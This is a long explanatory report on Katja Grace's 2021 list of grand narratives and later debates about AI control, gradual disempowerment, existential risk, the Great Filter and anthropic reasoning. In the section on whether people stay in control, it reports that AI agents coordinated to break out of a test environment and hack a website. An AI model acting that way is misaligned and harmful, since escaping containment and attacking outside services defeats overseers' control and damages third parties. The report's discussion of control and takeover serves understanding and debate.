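# Katja Grace's "What is going on in the world?" and rival grand narratives

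## What the post lists and how it weighs the entries

*What is going on in the world?* is a list of 24 competing answers to the question in its title. Katja Grace, who researches the future effects of artificial intelligence (AI), published it on her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, on 17 January 2021. Each answer is something a person might regard as the main event of the present era, from the decline of the United States to the chance that the world is a computer simulation. Grace said she wrote the list to help people think about what part to take in events.

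The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Archived copies show 90 points (a tally of readers' votes) and 48 comments on LessWrong, and 103 points and 26 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grace's five other LessWrong posts between 14 and 18 January scored lower, with between 6 and 41 points each.

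Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop and what experts expect of it. According to her website, *Katja Grace*, she earlier studied human ecology and science communication, and has been on Time magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. She is best known for surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gathered forecasts from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It was the largest survey of its kind, according to Time's September 2024 profile, *Katja Grace*.

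That survey came after the list. Grace's earlier thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), is more closely related to it. The thesis examined three principles of anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in a particular situation. Two of the principles reliably gave a higher risk of human extinction than people otherwise assume, and the third did so under some settings. One of the list's 24 entries is close to a one-sentence version of that result.

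### What Grace means by a narrative

Grace calls her answers "high level narratives" and "the central plot". Each is a short story about what matters most in the present era, which a person can use to decide what role to take in it. She closes by asking readers who have already chosen among ways to improve the world whether some simple story makes sense of their choices. A narrative can therefore be a reason for a decision or a later account of what the person must have believed when making it.

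An entry may contain a claim of fact, a claim that this fact matters more than others, and an implied role. The entry on space has all three. The factual claim is that most of the resources that will ever be available are in space, that no property rights cover them, and that they may go to whoever is best at grabbing them, beginning fairly soon by historical standards. Astronomers and lawyers could check most of that. The claim of importance depends on the word "most", because if nearly everything of use is beyond Earth, the rules for dividing it up matter more than almost any quarrel over what is already here. Astronomers can't settle this claim, since it depends on how much a person cares about the distant future. Grace doesn't state the role, but someone who accepted the entry would have reason to work on rules for space before anybody can reach the resources in bulk.

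Few entries are so complete. The one on the pandemic is a single descriptive sentence, and only its inclusion on the list marks it as important. In several others, Grace adds that hardly anyone is paying attention. These include consciousness, existential risk, trade between agents who never meet, and the comparison of good causes. Readers who accept that a problem is important often also need to know that it is neglected before they can see a role for themselves, since one more person adds little to a huge problem that already occupies thousands.

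### The 24 entries

Grace lists her bullet points without headings and in no evident order. The grouping below is this report's, and some entries could fit in more than one group.

**Decline (two entries).** In the first entry, the United States is falling apart within years. Grace's evidence includes polarization, violent unrest, a failed response to the pandemic with economic damage to follow, Donald Trump's lasting popularity, and the death of one in a thousand Americans from infectious disease in 2020. That figure is about right, since Covid-19 killed some 350,000 people that year in a country of 330 million. In the second entry, Western civilization is declining over roughly half a century. It can no longer build things it once could, and economic growth has apparently stopped accelerating toward a "singularity", a point at which change becomes too fast to forecast. The timescale affects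 a person's role, since someone who expects collapse within a few years might go into electoral politics or move abroad, while a fifty-year decline leaves time to study why building became so hard.

**AI (two entries).** An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting in the world, as opposed to a tool that a person wields. In one entry such agents will control the future, and which ones people create is the only thing about the present that will matter in the long run. Six subplots sit beneath it:

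- avoiding doom requires aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals and conduct fit what people want or ought to want, and this is hard;
- arms races make matters much worse;
- it matters a lot which technologies come first and who gets them, while many groups follow local incentives;
- seeing the situation more clearly in advance helps every other effort;
- the main task is to find any levers at all;
- the main task is to recruit people with the energy to pull them.

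In the other AI entry, AI is a powerful force for good, and faster progress brings health and prosperity sooner, as long as AI poses no existential risk.

**Institutions and government (three entries).** The first entry is that institutions of every sort could be far better, and that improving them would help in many fields at once because they allow large numbers of people to deal with one another productively. The second is about governments. Excellent ones are scarce and terrible ones common, yet scholars have probably produced plenty of theory about how to govern, and a single excellent state built on principles that scale might influence others. The third is that uncorrected externalities fill the world and are "wrecking everything". Externalities are the costs or benefits of an action that fall on people other than the one who decides, such as the harm to neighbours from a factory's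 smoke when the owner pays nothing for it. A tax on smoke would "internalize" the cost by making the owner bear it.

**Three entries concern suffering and wasted effort.** In the first, most people are suffering, or fall far short of what they could be, for reasons that someone could fix. In the second, most human effort goes into things of no lasting value. In the third, people can do only a minuscule fraction of the things worth doing and hardly compare the options systematically, so massive good intentions go to projects that are probably much less good than the alternatives. Effective altruism was founded on more or less the same complaint.

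**Weapons, biotechnology and other dangers (four entries).** Some weapons could destroy civilization immediately, and the people who control them are not perfectly reliable. Biotechnology may soon put extremely dangerous tools into personal laboratories and so create a "vulnerable world", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a level of technology at which devastation becomes almost certain unless humanity governs itself much more tightly than it does today. For example, if a million small laboratories each had a one in a million chance per year of making a catastrophic pathogen, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be about 63%. Another entry makes the same point about advancing technology in general. The fourth is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. According to this narrative, vastly more is at stake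 there than anywhere else, and the world barely responds.

Two entries concern space. One is about its resources, and the other is about the Great Filter, whatever step or steps make it rare for lifeless matter to become a civilization visible across space. According to this second entry, anthropic reasoning and an apparently empty sky suggest that humanity is very likely in such a filter, that it will probably kill us, and that it is unlikely to be AI.

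**Death and the pandemic (two entries).** "Everyone is going to die, the way things stand" is the shortest entry on the list. Grace does not name a cause, though ageing is the natural reading, and "the way things stand" presents mortality as a problem somebody might work on rather than a fixed condition. The pandemic entry, which comes last, describes a world in hiding, immobilized and wasted. This entry and the one on American collapse, which Grace wrote three days before the end of Trump's first term, have dated the most.

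**Philosophical puzzles (six entries).** These need the most explanation. One is that nothing we do matters, and Grace offers four possible reasons before trailing off with a question mark:

- Moral non-realism is the view that there are no moral facts, so that nothing is good or bad independently of what people think or feel.
- Infinite ethics begins from the possibility that the universe is infinite and holds an infinite amount of happiness and misery. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves the total where it was, so a theory that ranks actions by the total cannot tell a rescue from a massacre.
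- If we live in a simulation, our actions may not have the lasting effects that we suppose.
- A Boltzmann brain is a brain that random motion of particles throws together by chance, complete with false memories of a life. In a universe that lasts long enough, such brains might outnumber ordinary ones. A person who was one would have no past, and almost certainly no future in which an action could matter.

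Simulation also has its own entry. The entry on quantum worlds draws on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Grace complains that people leave those branches out of all their dealings, but she does not say what they should do differently.

Acausal trade is a bargain between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other. Suppose two agents in mutually unreachable parts of the universe can each work out how the other reasons. Each might then do something the other values, because it expects the other to reason the same way and do likewise. Grace writes that there is reason to think such trade should be a major factor in what humanity does in the long term, and that humanity is ill prepared for it.

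The entry on consciousness is more down to earth. In it, people care a great deal about conscious experience but do not understand it, and often believe nobody ever will. Yet they are about to create things that are very likely conscious. Grace does not name AI, but it is the obvious candidate, and the entry would fit about as well in the AI group.

### A gamble on the whole world

The sixth puzzle is about expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. To apply it, a person takes each option, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Grace regards the theory as the basis of our best understanding of how to behave, but sees reason to doubt that it captures what we want.

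Her example is a gamble that destroys the world in all but one case in a trillion, and in that one case delivers a proportionately greater utopia. Let a destroyed world have value 0, the present world value 1, and the utopia value *U*. The expected value of the gamble is then

*U* × 1/10¹² + 0 × (1 − 1/10¹²) = *U*/10¹².

If the utopia is exactly a trillion times as good as the present world, the gamble is worth 1, the same as declining, so the two choices are equally good under the theory. If the utopia is two trillion times as good, the gamble is worth 2, and accepting is the better choice under the theory. Yet almost nobody would accept a gamble that ends the world in 999,999,999,999 cases out of a trillion.

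Diminishing returns do not remove the difficulty. Someone may think a trillion happy planets less than a trillion times as good as one, but *U* measures how good the utopia is after any such discount. Treating destruction as worse than nothing only raises the threshold. If destruction counts as −1, the gamble wins once *U* passes about two trillion. A more promising response is to cap value, so that no utopia could ever be a trillion times as good as the present, but then even enormous improvements count for almost nothing near the cap. One could also ignore very small probabilities, but would then have to say where the cut-off lies and why a risk just below it should count for nothing.

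Grace pairs this gamble with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises, without evidence, to help an astronomical number of people in return. If the victim puts the chance that the stranger is honest at one in 10²⁰, the stranger can promise to help 10³⁰ people, so the expected number helped is ten billion. However low the victim sets the odds, the stranger can promise enough to make the expected gain outweigh the loss of the wallet, at least if the victim's trust doesn't shrink as fast as the promise grows.

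This puzzle affects other entries on the list, because people often argue for work on existential risk, and might argue for acausal trade, by multiplying a modest probability by colossal stakes. Anyone who gives up expected utility theory to refuse the gamble needs another reason to let colossal stakes dominate elsewhere. The case for work on existential risk can still hold if the risk is large enough to worry about without the multiplication, but the case for acausal trade looks more vulnerable.

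### How the post weighs them

Grace does not rank the entries or assign them probabilities. She gives almost no evidence for them, apart from the signs of decline she cites for the United States and the West. She calls the list a draft and asks what to add. The few figures in it are a death rate, some dates and timescales, and the odds in a thought experiment.

That leaves the wording, which varies a good deal. Some entries are hedged: there is a "strong chance" that we live in a simulation, humanity "may be" in a vulnerable world, and there is "reason to think" that acausal trade should matter. Others state flatly that AI agents will control the future and that there are vast quantum worlds. These phrases are better read as the way someone who already believed each story would tell it, as one would expect in a list of alternatives, than as a scale of Grace's confidence. Physicists disagree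 about whether the many worlds exist, yet that entry is worded more flatly than the one about dangerous technology, for which the evidence is much more ordinary.

Even where Grace hedges, her wording leaves a wide range of probabilities. If "very likely" in the Great Filter entry means 80% to 95%, and "likely to kill us" means 55% to 80% if we are in a filter, then the chance that the filter kills us is between 44% and 76%. These percentages are illustrative, and they apply only to someone who accepts the entry's opening condition, that we take anthropic reasoning and our observations of space seriously.

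Grace later published a kind of weighing for a much narrower list, but the 2021 list has nothing comparable. In August 2024, *world spirit sock stack*, the Substack edition of her blog, linked to an AI Impacts post with ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, together with polls on which were the most compelling.

Most of the factual claims can be true at once, so a person need not choose among them as descriptions. American politics could be decaying while unreliable people control terrible weapons, factories pollute for free and everyone grows old. Some entries are special cases of others. Dangerous biotechnology is one way advancing technology can make the world vulnerable, and both belong under existential risk if the damage would be permanent.

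The entries compete over what is important, most sharply where Grace uses superlatives. If the choice of AI agents is the only thing about the present that will matter in the long run, then pandemics and constitutions matter only so far as they affect that choice. The existential-risk entry makes a similarly sweeping claim for a wider class of dangers. The two entries agree if AI accounts for nearly all of the danger, but conflict if engineered diseases or nuclear war could also end humanity. The entry that nothing matters conflicts with all the others about importance, though it can be compatible with the same facts about epidemics and weapons.

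A few entries do conflict on the facts. If the Great Filter is likely to kill humanity and is unlikely to be AI, then AI agents will probably not be around to control the future, unless they outlive their makers and remain invisible from afar. The simulation idea appears in two entries with different implications. In the entry on futility, it is a reason why nothing we do matters, but in its own entry it changes how relevant each action is, which might mean that some actions matter more than we assume.

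Conditional entries need separate handling, because a person can accept the whole sentence and still reject the role that seems to follow from it. The hopeful entry on AI is the clearest example. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to cause extinction can agree with it fully, since its case for speed applies only if AI poses no such risk. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will take it as a reason to build faster. The subplot about arms races supports restraint instead, and one person can hardly devote a career to both.

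## The narratives about AI, and how they stand in 2026

Grace's main entry on AI is a single sentence that contains three premises:

1. AI agents will control the future.
2. Which agents people create decides how that future goes.
3. Nothing else about the present era will matter in the long run.

A person can accept one of these without accepting the next. Someone might expect agents to end up in control but doubt that anyone alive can really choose which ones, because competition will select the same kinds whatever their makers want. Someone else might think the choice is very important but also believe that a nuclear war would matter in the long run. Grace later published an argument for worrying about control.

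### What the subplots ask of people

If aligned AI is necessary and hard to build, the obvious role is technical research into how to give a system the right goals and how to tell whether it has them. If arms races make matters much worse, the role is political work on treaties, laws and agreements between companies to slow down. In the subplot about seeing the situation clearly, the role is forecasting, and Grace's own surveys of AI researchers fit it well. She singles out this subplot because she thinks better foresight has "a decent chance" of replacing some of the others with truer ones.

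The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar division. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he writes that safe development depends on three things: progress in safety techniques, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

The subplot about which technologies come first, and who gets them, has no counterpart in Carlsmith's scheme. It might lead someone to work on software that repairs security flaws before software that exploits them becomes common, but it can also be a reason to race. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The forecaster Eli Lifland disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He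 wanted a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Both men care who builds AI first, but they differ over how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far more than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country could not be enough.

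There is certainly a race. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reported that President Trump told world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." It is harder to establish that racing makes things much worse, but Anthropic's conduct is some evidence that it does. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quoted a promise by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company would not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei acknowledged that this was much shorter than the 60 days or more he had discussed in the same essay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who was scathing about the offer, described Anthropic as racing mainly against OpenAI. Anthropic publicly favors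 slowing down, so competition is probably part of the reason it committed to only two weeks.

The last two subplots are in tension. If the main task is finding any levers at all, then nobody yet knows what works, and the useful people are strategists who try things out. Making recruitment the main task assumes that the levers are already known and only need more people to pull them. Someone who believes the first subplot has little reason to recruit, except to get more people searching for levers.

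### Grace's account of 2026

In *AI*, published on 25 April, Grace (2026) explains why she considers advanced AI more worrying than earlier technologies. She had covered the same material in a 2023 talk. She sees two big changes, in the supply of thinking and in the number of agents, and each has two parts.

Until recently, useful thinking, which Grace calls cognitive labor, came from human brains, so it has been expensive and slow to expand. Past generations increased the supply by having more children and by inventing concepts and tools, but a larger population also has more thinking to do, and people still have to think to use tools. AI will make thinking cheap and abundant, a change Grace compares to the move from gathering wild plants to farming them.

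AI will also make it easier to concentrate control over thinking in a few hands. Each person is born with one brain. The head of a large company may indirectly control a million times as much thinking, but the employees keep some of it for themselves and use it to consider their political interests, learn about the world and negotiate. Once anyone with money can buy thinking in bulk, far more of it may be used against ordinary people. A voter who now has to see through a professional campaign might face the equivalent of a thousand strategists assigned to her alone.

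The other big change is the arrival of what Grace calls "new guys". A guy is an agent, human or artificial, as opposed to software that effectively thinks but has no agenda. Companies are trying hard to turn AI into agents, since an agent is worth more than a bundle of tools. Until now, new guys have come only from human procreation, aside from animals such as dogs, which command too little cognitive labor to matter much. Companies will be able to create new AI agents easily and will have endless uses for them, so Grace expects their number to explode.

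These newcomers will also be strange, unlike earlier ones, who were human and shared a great deal with the people already here. Nobody knows very well how advanced AI minds work, what they value, or what they would do if they did not have to fear that humans would disempower them.

Grace thinks that probably none of the four developments would threaten extinction on its own. Abundant thinking by itself "seems actively great", and an unequal distribution of it would be bad but not fatal. She sees danger in the combination, because most of the new thinking seems likely to end up with the new agents, whose values she thinks are not conducive to a long and flourishing human future. A million brilliant alien minds could outmaneuver everyone else, whereas a million alien minds with the brainpower of dogs would be a nuisance, and a million brilliant tools under human direction might be a blessing.

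In this account, Grace explained how control might pass to agents, which she had not done in the 2021 entry. She wrote "seems likely" where she had once written "will", and she dropped the claim that nothing else matters. She also included inequality between people, which the 2021 entry touches on only through the subplot about who gets things first. Arms races and roles for the reader are missing from this account.

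The fact that nobody knows what future AI will value doesn't show that its values will be bad for people. Grace's pessimistic conclusion requires a further premise, for example that only a small share of the values an AI could have would leave much room for humans. Her argument also assumes that the thinking will belong to the AI agents and not to the companies and people who run them.

### Whether people stay in control

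The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are well-known opponents of that assumption. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology* through the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, a tool that may transform society but that people can and should control. The essay describes present AI, makes a prediction about the foreseeable future and recommends how to treat AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that control will stay mainly with people and organizations, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of many jobs.

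Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if AI itself improves quickly, because the change happens in stages and each stage has its own speed limit. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then have to build products from it, people have to learn to use the products, organizations have to rearrange their work, and sometimes laws have to change.

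Their argument about safety is separate. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 restatement, they wrote that control without alignment is possible and does not even seem particularly hard. Banks, for example, count the till at the end of the day instead of relying on the cashier's character. Similarly, an AI whose goals nobody fully trusts may be safe enough if people limit what it can access and check what it does.

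The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives soon, rejects both arguments. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other theses, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is sufficient. According to Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, OpenAI's agents coordinated in the summer of 2026 to break out of a test environment and hack the website Hugging Face. They also exchanged tens of thousands of messages describing what they were doing. The failed containment suggests that this kind of control is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed, but people could read the agents' messages afterwards.

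Narayanan and Kapoor have fared better on the economic side. In September 2026 Narayanan observed that many companies and teams now have AI write practically all their code. This is the kind of wide use Grace had in mind, at least in one industry. Yet these firms still need human engineers, and the benefit to people who use the software remains unclear. Narayanan expects the same elsewhere, with AI doing any task a person can specify and people doing the work in between that is hard to specify.

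Narayanan also said this could stop being true with recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. He thinks human bottlenecks are essential for staying in control, and that control can break if the loop fully closes. He and Kapoor had already conceded in a footnote to their 2025 restatement that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such a loop comes about. They do not expect it to produce superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside its technical design. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summarizes the opposing view, which starts from the same loop, as the belief that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that such systems will transform the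 world very soon afterwards.

Some of the people who might build such systems deny that the outcome is fixed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in an interview on 18 November 2026 that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Twelve days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They have a commercial interest in seeming responsible, and their proposal is not binding. Still, if such limits are possible, whether agents take control depends partly on what people decide, so Grace's "will" is too strong and "may, unless people prevent it" would be easier to defend.

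### Whether the right agents would be enough

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Grace's wording was too narrow and offered a broader version, in which AI systems "will control the future or simply destroy our future" and all that matters about the present in the long run is how our actions influence that outcome. This covers three cases that the original leaves out. AI could cause human extinction and then do little else, and it would be odd to call that control. The systems responsible might not be agents in the usual sense. The outcome might also depend on when, how and under what incentives people deploy AI, as well as on which systems they build.

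The commenter pointed out that even the broader version does not clearly cover people deliberately using AI to do harm. A government could do enormous harm with an AI agent perfectly aligned with that government, and someone could do the same with a set of tools that have no goals.

The most developed alternative is about incentives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI seizing power. Economies, states and cultures now serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. Firms, for instance, produce what ordinary people want because ordinary people have wages to spend. In the United States, pay for labor has stayed near 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending.

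If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, a firm that insists on human workers and careful human oversight would lose business to one that doesn't. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and consumers would lose influence as a result. A state that taxes AI profits would no longer depend on its citizens' earnings, and if machines staffed the police and the army, it would no longer depend on officers to follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens.

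Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI profits and share out the money, would not solve the problem, because people would then depend entirely on a government that no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have no say in what happens. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning each system separately is not enough.

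The comparison with oil states gives the scenario some support, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive the loss of the dependence on citizens that helped to create them. The scenario also assumes that AI will keep improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, finds this assumption in all of them. No oil state has ever had soldiers and a tax base made up entirely of machines, so the historical evidence is weak both for and against the scenario.

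Grace thinks unequal access to thinking is bad but not fatal until agents with unsuitable values hold most of it. Kulveit and colleagues think even obedient AI can cause a catastrophe if it removes the need for people. This difference affects what people should do, because alignment researchers can help with Grace's problem but only partly with Kulveit's, which also needs economists and constitutional lawyers.

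Altman and Brockman also worry that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is far beyond their understanding. If "aligned" means that the AI does what people ought to want, losing control of it need not be a disaster. Those who still object to losing control must think that people should govern themselves even when something else would govern them better.

### Whether anything else matters

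The premise that nothing else matters in the long run is the hardest to defend. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, labor law and the tax system affect the outcome as much as the design of any agent does. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the present is one period of history among others, and many things about it matter.

A commenter on LessWrong objected to Grace's entry on existential risk, which says that vastly more is at stake in such risks than in anything else. The commenter thought this claim seemed to assume that nothing else has a substantial or predictable effect on those risks. They doubted that assumption, though with less confidence than in their other disagreements with the list, and mentioned power struggles whose visible stakes are much lower.

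To see the force of the objection, suppose an election result changes the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand. With eight billion people alive, that is 800,000 lives in expectation, before counting anybody not yet born. So an ordinary political fight can have enormous stakes if it makes extinction more or less likely. A defender of the entry can correctly reply that these are the stakes of existential risk, but then the entry no longer gives people a reason to leave ordinary politics for something more important. The word "predictable" matters more, because if nobody can tell which election result lowers the risk, the two possibilities cancel out and the calculation gives no reason to support either side.

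The entry can also guide choices in a weaker form. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum very tentatively estimated the total existential risk by 2120 at 13%, and thought even a considerably lower figure might lead to similar choices. On this view, some people should act as though the entry were true, while others act on different narratives.

Grace's complaint that the world barely responds to existential risk is out of date, at least for AI. On 10 September 2026 Thompson reported that dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad were calling for new AI safety rules after an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears of uncontrolled AI. Action has been slower than attention, and in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their newsletter that the US federal government had still taken no concrete action, even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency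 and auditing. They want governments to invest in resilience, for instance by protecting hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks, because restricting the best models gives governments only a few months before similar ones become widely available.

### AI as a force for good

Grace's hopeful entry is less useful than it looks because it applies only if AI poses no existential risk at all. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is exactly zero, and the entry gives no guidance to someone who puts it at 2%.

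The LessWrong user wolajacy drops the condition in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), arguing that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. In wolajacy's view, progress has relied on better chips and rapidly growing investment, and investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably become a long stagnation that would be hard to reverse.

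Some invented numbers show what the argument needs. Let success be worth 1, and let both extinction and a future without superintelligence be worth 0. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 20% risk of extinction, that waiting would cut the risk to 5%, and that a pause has a probability *w* of becoming permanent. Going ahead is worth 0.8, and pausing is worth 0.95 × (1 − *w*). Pausing is better as long as *w* is below about 16%. If a permanent pause would leave a world worth half as much as success, the threshold rises to about 33%. The case for going ahead therefore depends on how likely a pause is to become permanent and how bad that would be. (It also depends on how much safety the delay would buy, and Lifland would expect little from a short one.)

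The hopeful entry has another weak point, even if AI is perfectly safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits arrive when people put it to use, and that most of the delays occur at that stage. If they are right, faster research won't bring prosperity forward by much, and someone inspired by the entry might do more good by reforming hospitals or drug approval than by building a better model.

### AI that might be conscious

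In her entry on consciousness, Grace is confident that people are about to create conscious things, though she also thinks they do not understand consciousness. It is hard to be sure that a machine feels anything without knowing what makes a brain feel. But her point doesn't depend on that confidence. If there is a one in a hundred chance that an AI system can suffer, and companies run a billion copies, the expected number of suffering minds is ten million. The copies would probably all be conscious or all not, so the risk is a small chance of an immense wrong rather than a steady series of small ones.

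The explosion of agents that Grace predicts in her 2026 post makes this more pressing, though she doesn't discuss consciousness there. A "guy" in her sense has goals and acts on them, which is different from feeling anything.

According to the 2021 entry, very little attention was going into doing this well. *Is AI "normal"?* (2025) reported that by April 2025 Anthropic was spending time and money on studying AI "welfare", including what rights its models might deserve. One company's program does not make the subject a priority for the world. People might still treat beings that suffer as equipment, or give rights and property to systems that feel nothing. The latter would hasten the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

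## The disputes over the Great Filter and the simulation claim

The LessWrong commenter who disputed Grace's entry on existential risk also disputed two others, which claimed that humanity is very likely in a Great Filter and that there is a "strong chance" we live in a simulation. Both disputes were ultimately about how to count observers.

### A filter behind us or ahead

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the Great Filter to explain why space looks dead. Life on Earth spreads into every niche it can reach, and Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, expected some descendants of a technological species to spread among the stars within about a million years, changing what they colonized in ways others could see. Yet simple physical processes explain what astronomers observe. No such expansion seems to have started around any of roughly a billion trillion stars, so at least one step between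 dead matter and expansion must be extremely improbable.

Hanson's list of steps runs from a suitable star system through reproducing molecules, cells, sex and tool-using animals to present-day humanity, then an explosion of colonization. If the improbable step is the first cell, humanity has already passed it and may have a long future. If the improbable step lies between us and colonization, almost every civilization like ours fails to get past it. Hanson therefore thought finding extraterrestrial life would probably be bad news, since the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the more of the filter must lie ahead.

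In *Beware Future Filters*, a 2010 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson put our chance of starting a visible expansion at under 1% if even a tenth of the filter lies ahead. He measured the filter in powers of ten. The whole filter is a factor of a billion trillion, or 10²¹, so a tenth of it is about two powers of ten, or odds of roughly one in a hundred. In Grace's entry, the filter is likely to kill us, but a civilization might also fail to expand without going extinct, by stopping its would-be colonists forever.

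### What an empty sky can show

The commenter, who has a PhD in statistics, objected that an empty sky is very weak evidence about steps still to come. The expected number of civilizations is the number of stars, times the share with suitable planets, times the share of those on which life begins, and so on. Astronomers call this kind of formula the Drake equation. Each factor is uncertain, and many are themselves products of smaller uncertain factors.

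When many independent uncertain factors are multiplied, the logarithm of the product is the sum of their logarithms. By the central limit theorem, that sum roughly follows a bell curve, so the product roughly follows a log-normal distribution, which is lopsided with a long upper tail. Suppose someone's median estimate is one civilization, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The average is then about 40,000 civilizations. Someone who looked only at that average would be astonished by an empty sky, even though there is an even chance that the true number is below one.

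The empty sky lowers the estimate of the whole product, but mostly by lowering the estimates of the least certain factors. If the factors are independent and log-normal, each one's share of the reduction is proportional to its variance, the square of its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 50 powers of ten for the past steps and two for the future steps, giving variances of 2,500 and 4. If the empty sky lowers the product by 40 powers of ten, the estimated chance of success at the future steps falls by only 0.06 powers of ten, or about 14%.

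*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) had already made much the same argument. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the vast number of places where life could start and the absence of any sign of it. The paper's toy example multiplies nine factors to get the chance of a civilization at each of 100 billion stars. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the galaxy should hold about 100 civilizations and is almost certain not to be empty. If each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100, but the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time.

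Using ranges meant to reflect current science, Sandberg and his co-authors found a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They thought that estimates of how often life and intelligence arise could be wrong by 100 powers of ten or more, while estimates of how long civilizations last could be wrong by about seven. The lack of any sign of other civilizations therefore mostly suggests that life or intelligence is rare.

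The weak point is the range for the origin of life. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum assumed that life begins on at least 1% of habitable planets, changed a few other figures, and got a 6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and almost no chance that we are alone in the universe. The critic relied partly on how soon life appeared on Earth, which is weaker evidence than it seems.

Hanson's paper explains why with the example of five locks that take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick by trial and error. Someone with one hour will almost always fail to open all five. In the rare cases of success, the three hardest locks take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, so the times barely reveal which was hardest. Similarly, people can only look back on the history of a planet where every step needed to produce them happened in time.

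### Counting observers

Another LessWrong user replied that the commenter had left out half of Grace's premise. Her entry relies on anthropic reasoning as well as on what we see in the sky. She had published the anthropic argument in March 2010 in *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010), which uses the self-indication assumption (SIA). SIA treats a possible world as more likely the more observers it contains in one's own situation. A late filter lets more planets reach our stage than an early one does, so under SIA our existence favors a late filter.

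Hanson retold the argument in *Very Bad News* with three imaginary worlds of three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first world and before intelligence in the second, so only one planet in each reaches our stage. In the third world it comes just before space colonization, so all three planets reach our stage. Three of the five planets at our stage are therefore in the third world, and someone who initially thought the three worlds equally likely should now give the late filter a probability of 3/5.

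The effect is much larger with more realistic numbers. Suppose that one planet in 1,000 reaches our stage if the filter is early, and all 1,000 do if it is late. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the late filter becomes 1,000 times as likely as the early one. Someone who started by giving the late filter a 1% chance would end up giving it about 91%.

In a passage that Mark Xu quotes in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Grace thought SIA could make her fairly confident that half the filter lies ahead, even if she had started at one in a billion. The arithmetic works if the whole filter is 21 powers of ten, as Hanson has it. If half of them lie ahead, 10.5 lie behind us, compared with at least 20 if at most one lies ahead. At least three billion times as many civilizations would then reach our stage, which is enough to overturn odds of a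 billion to one. Hanson said the argument had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and made him far keener on building refuges.

The commenter conceded at once that "my arguments above do not apply", but still rejected anthropic reasoning from observations unique to one person, such as being alive in 2021 after about 107 billion earlier people. They accepted it from observations that many people share, such as living on a planet around a star like the sun.

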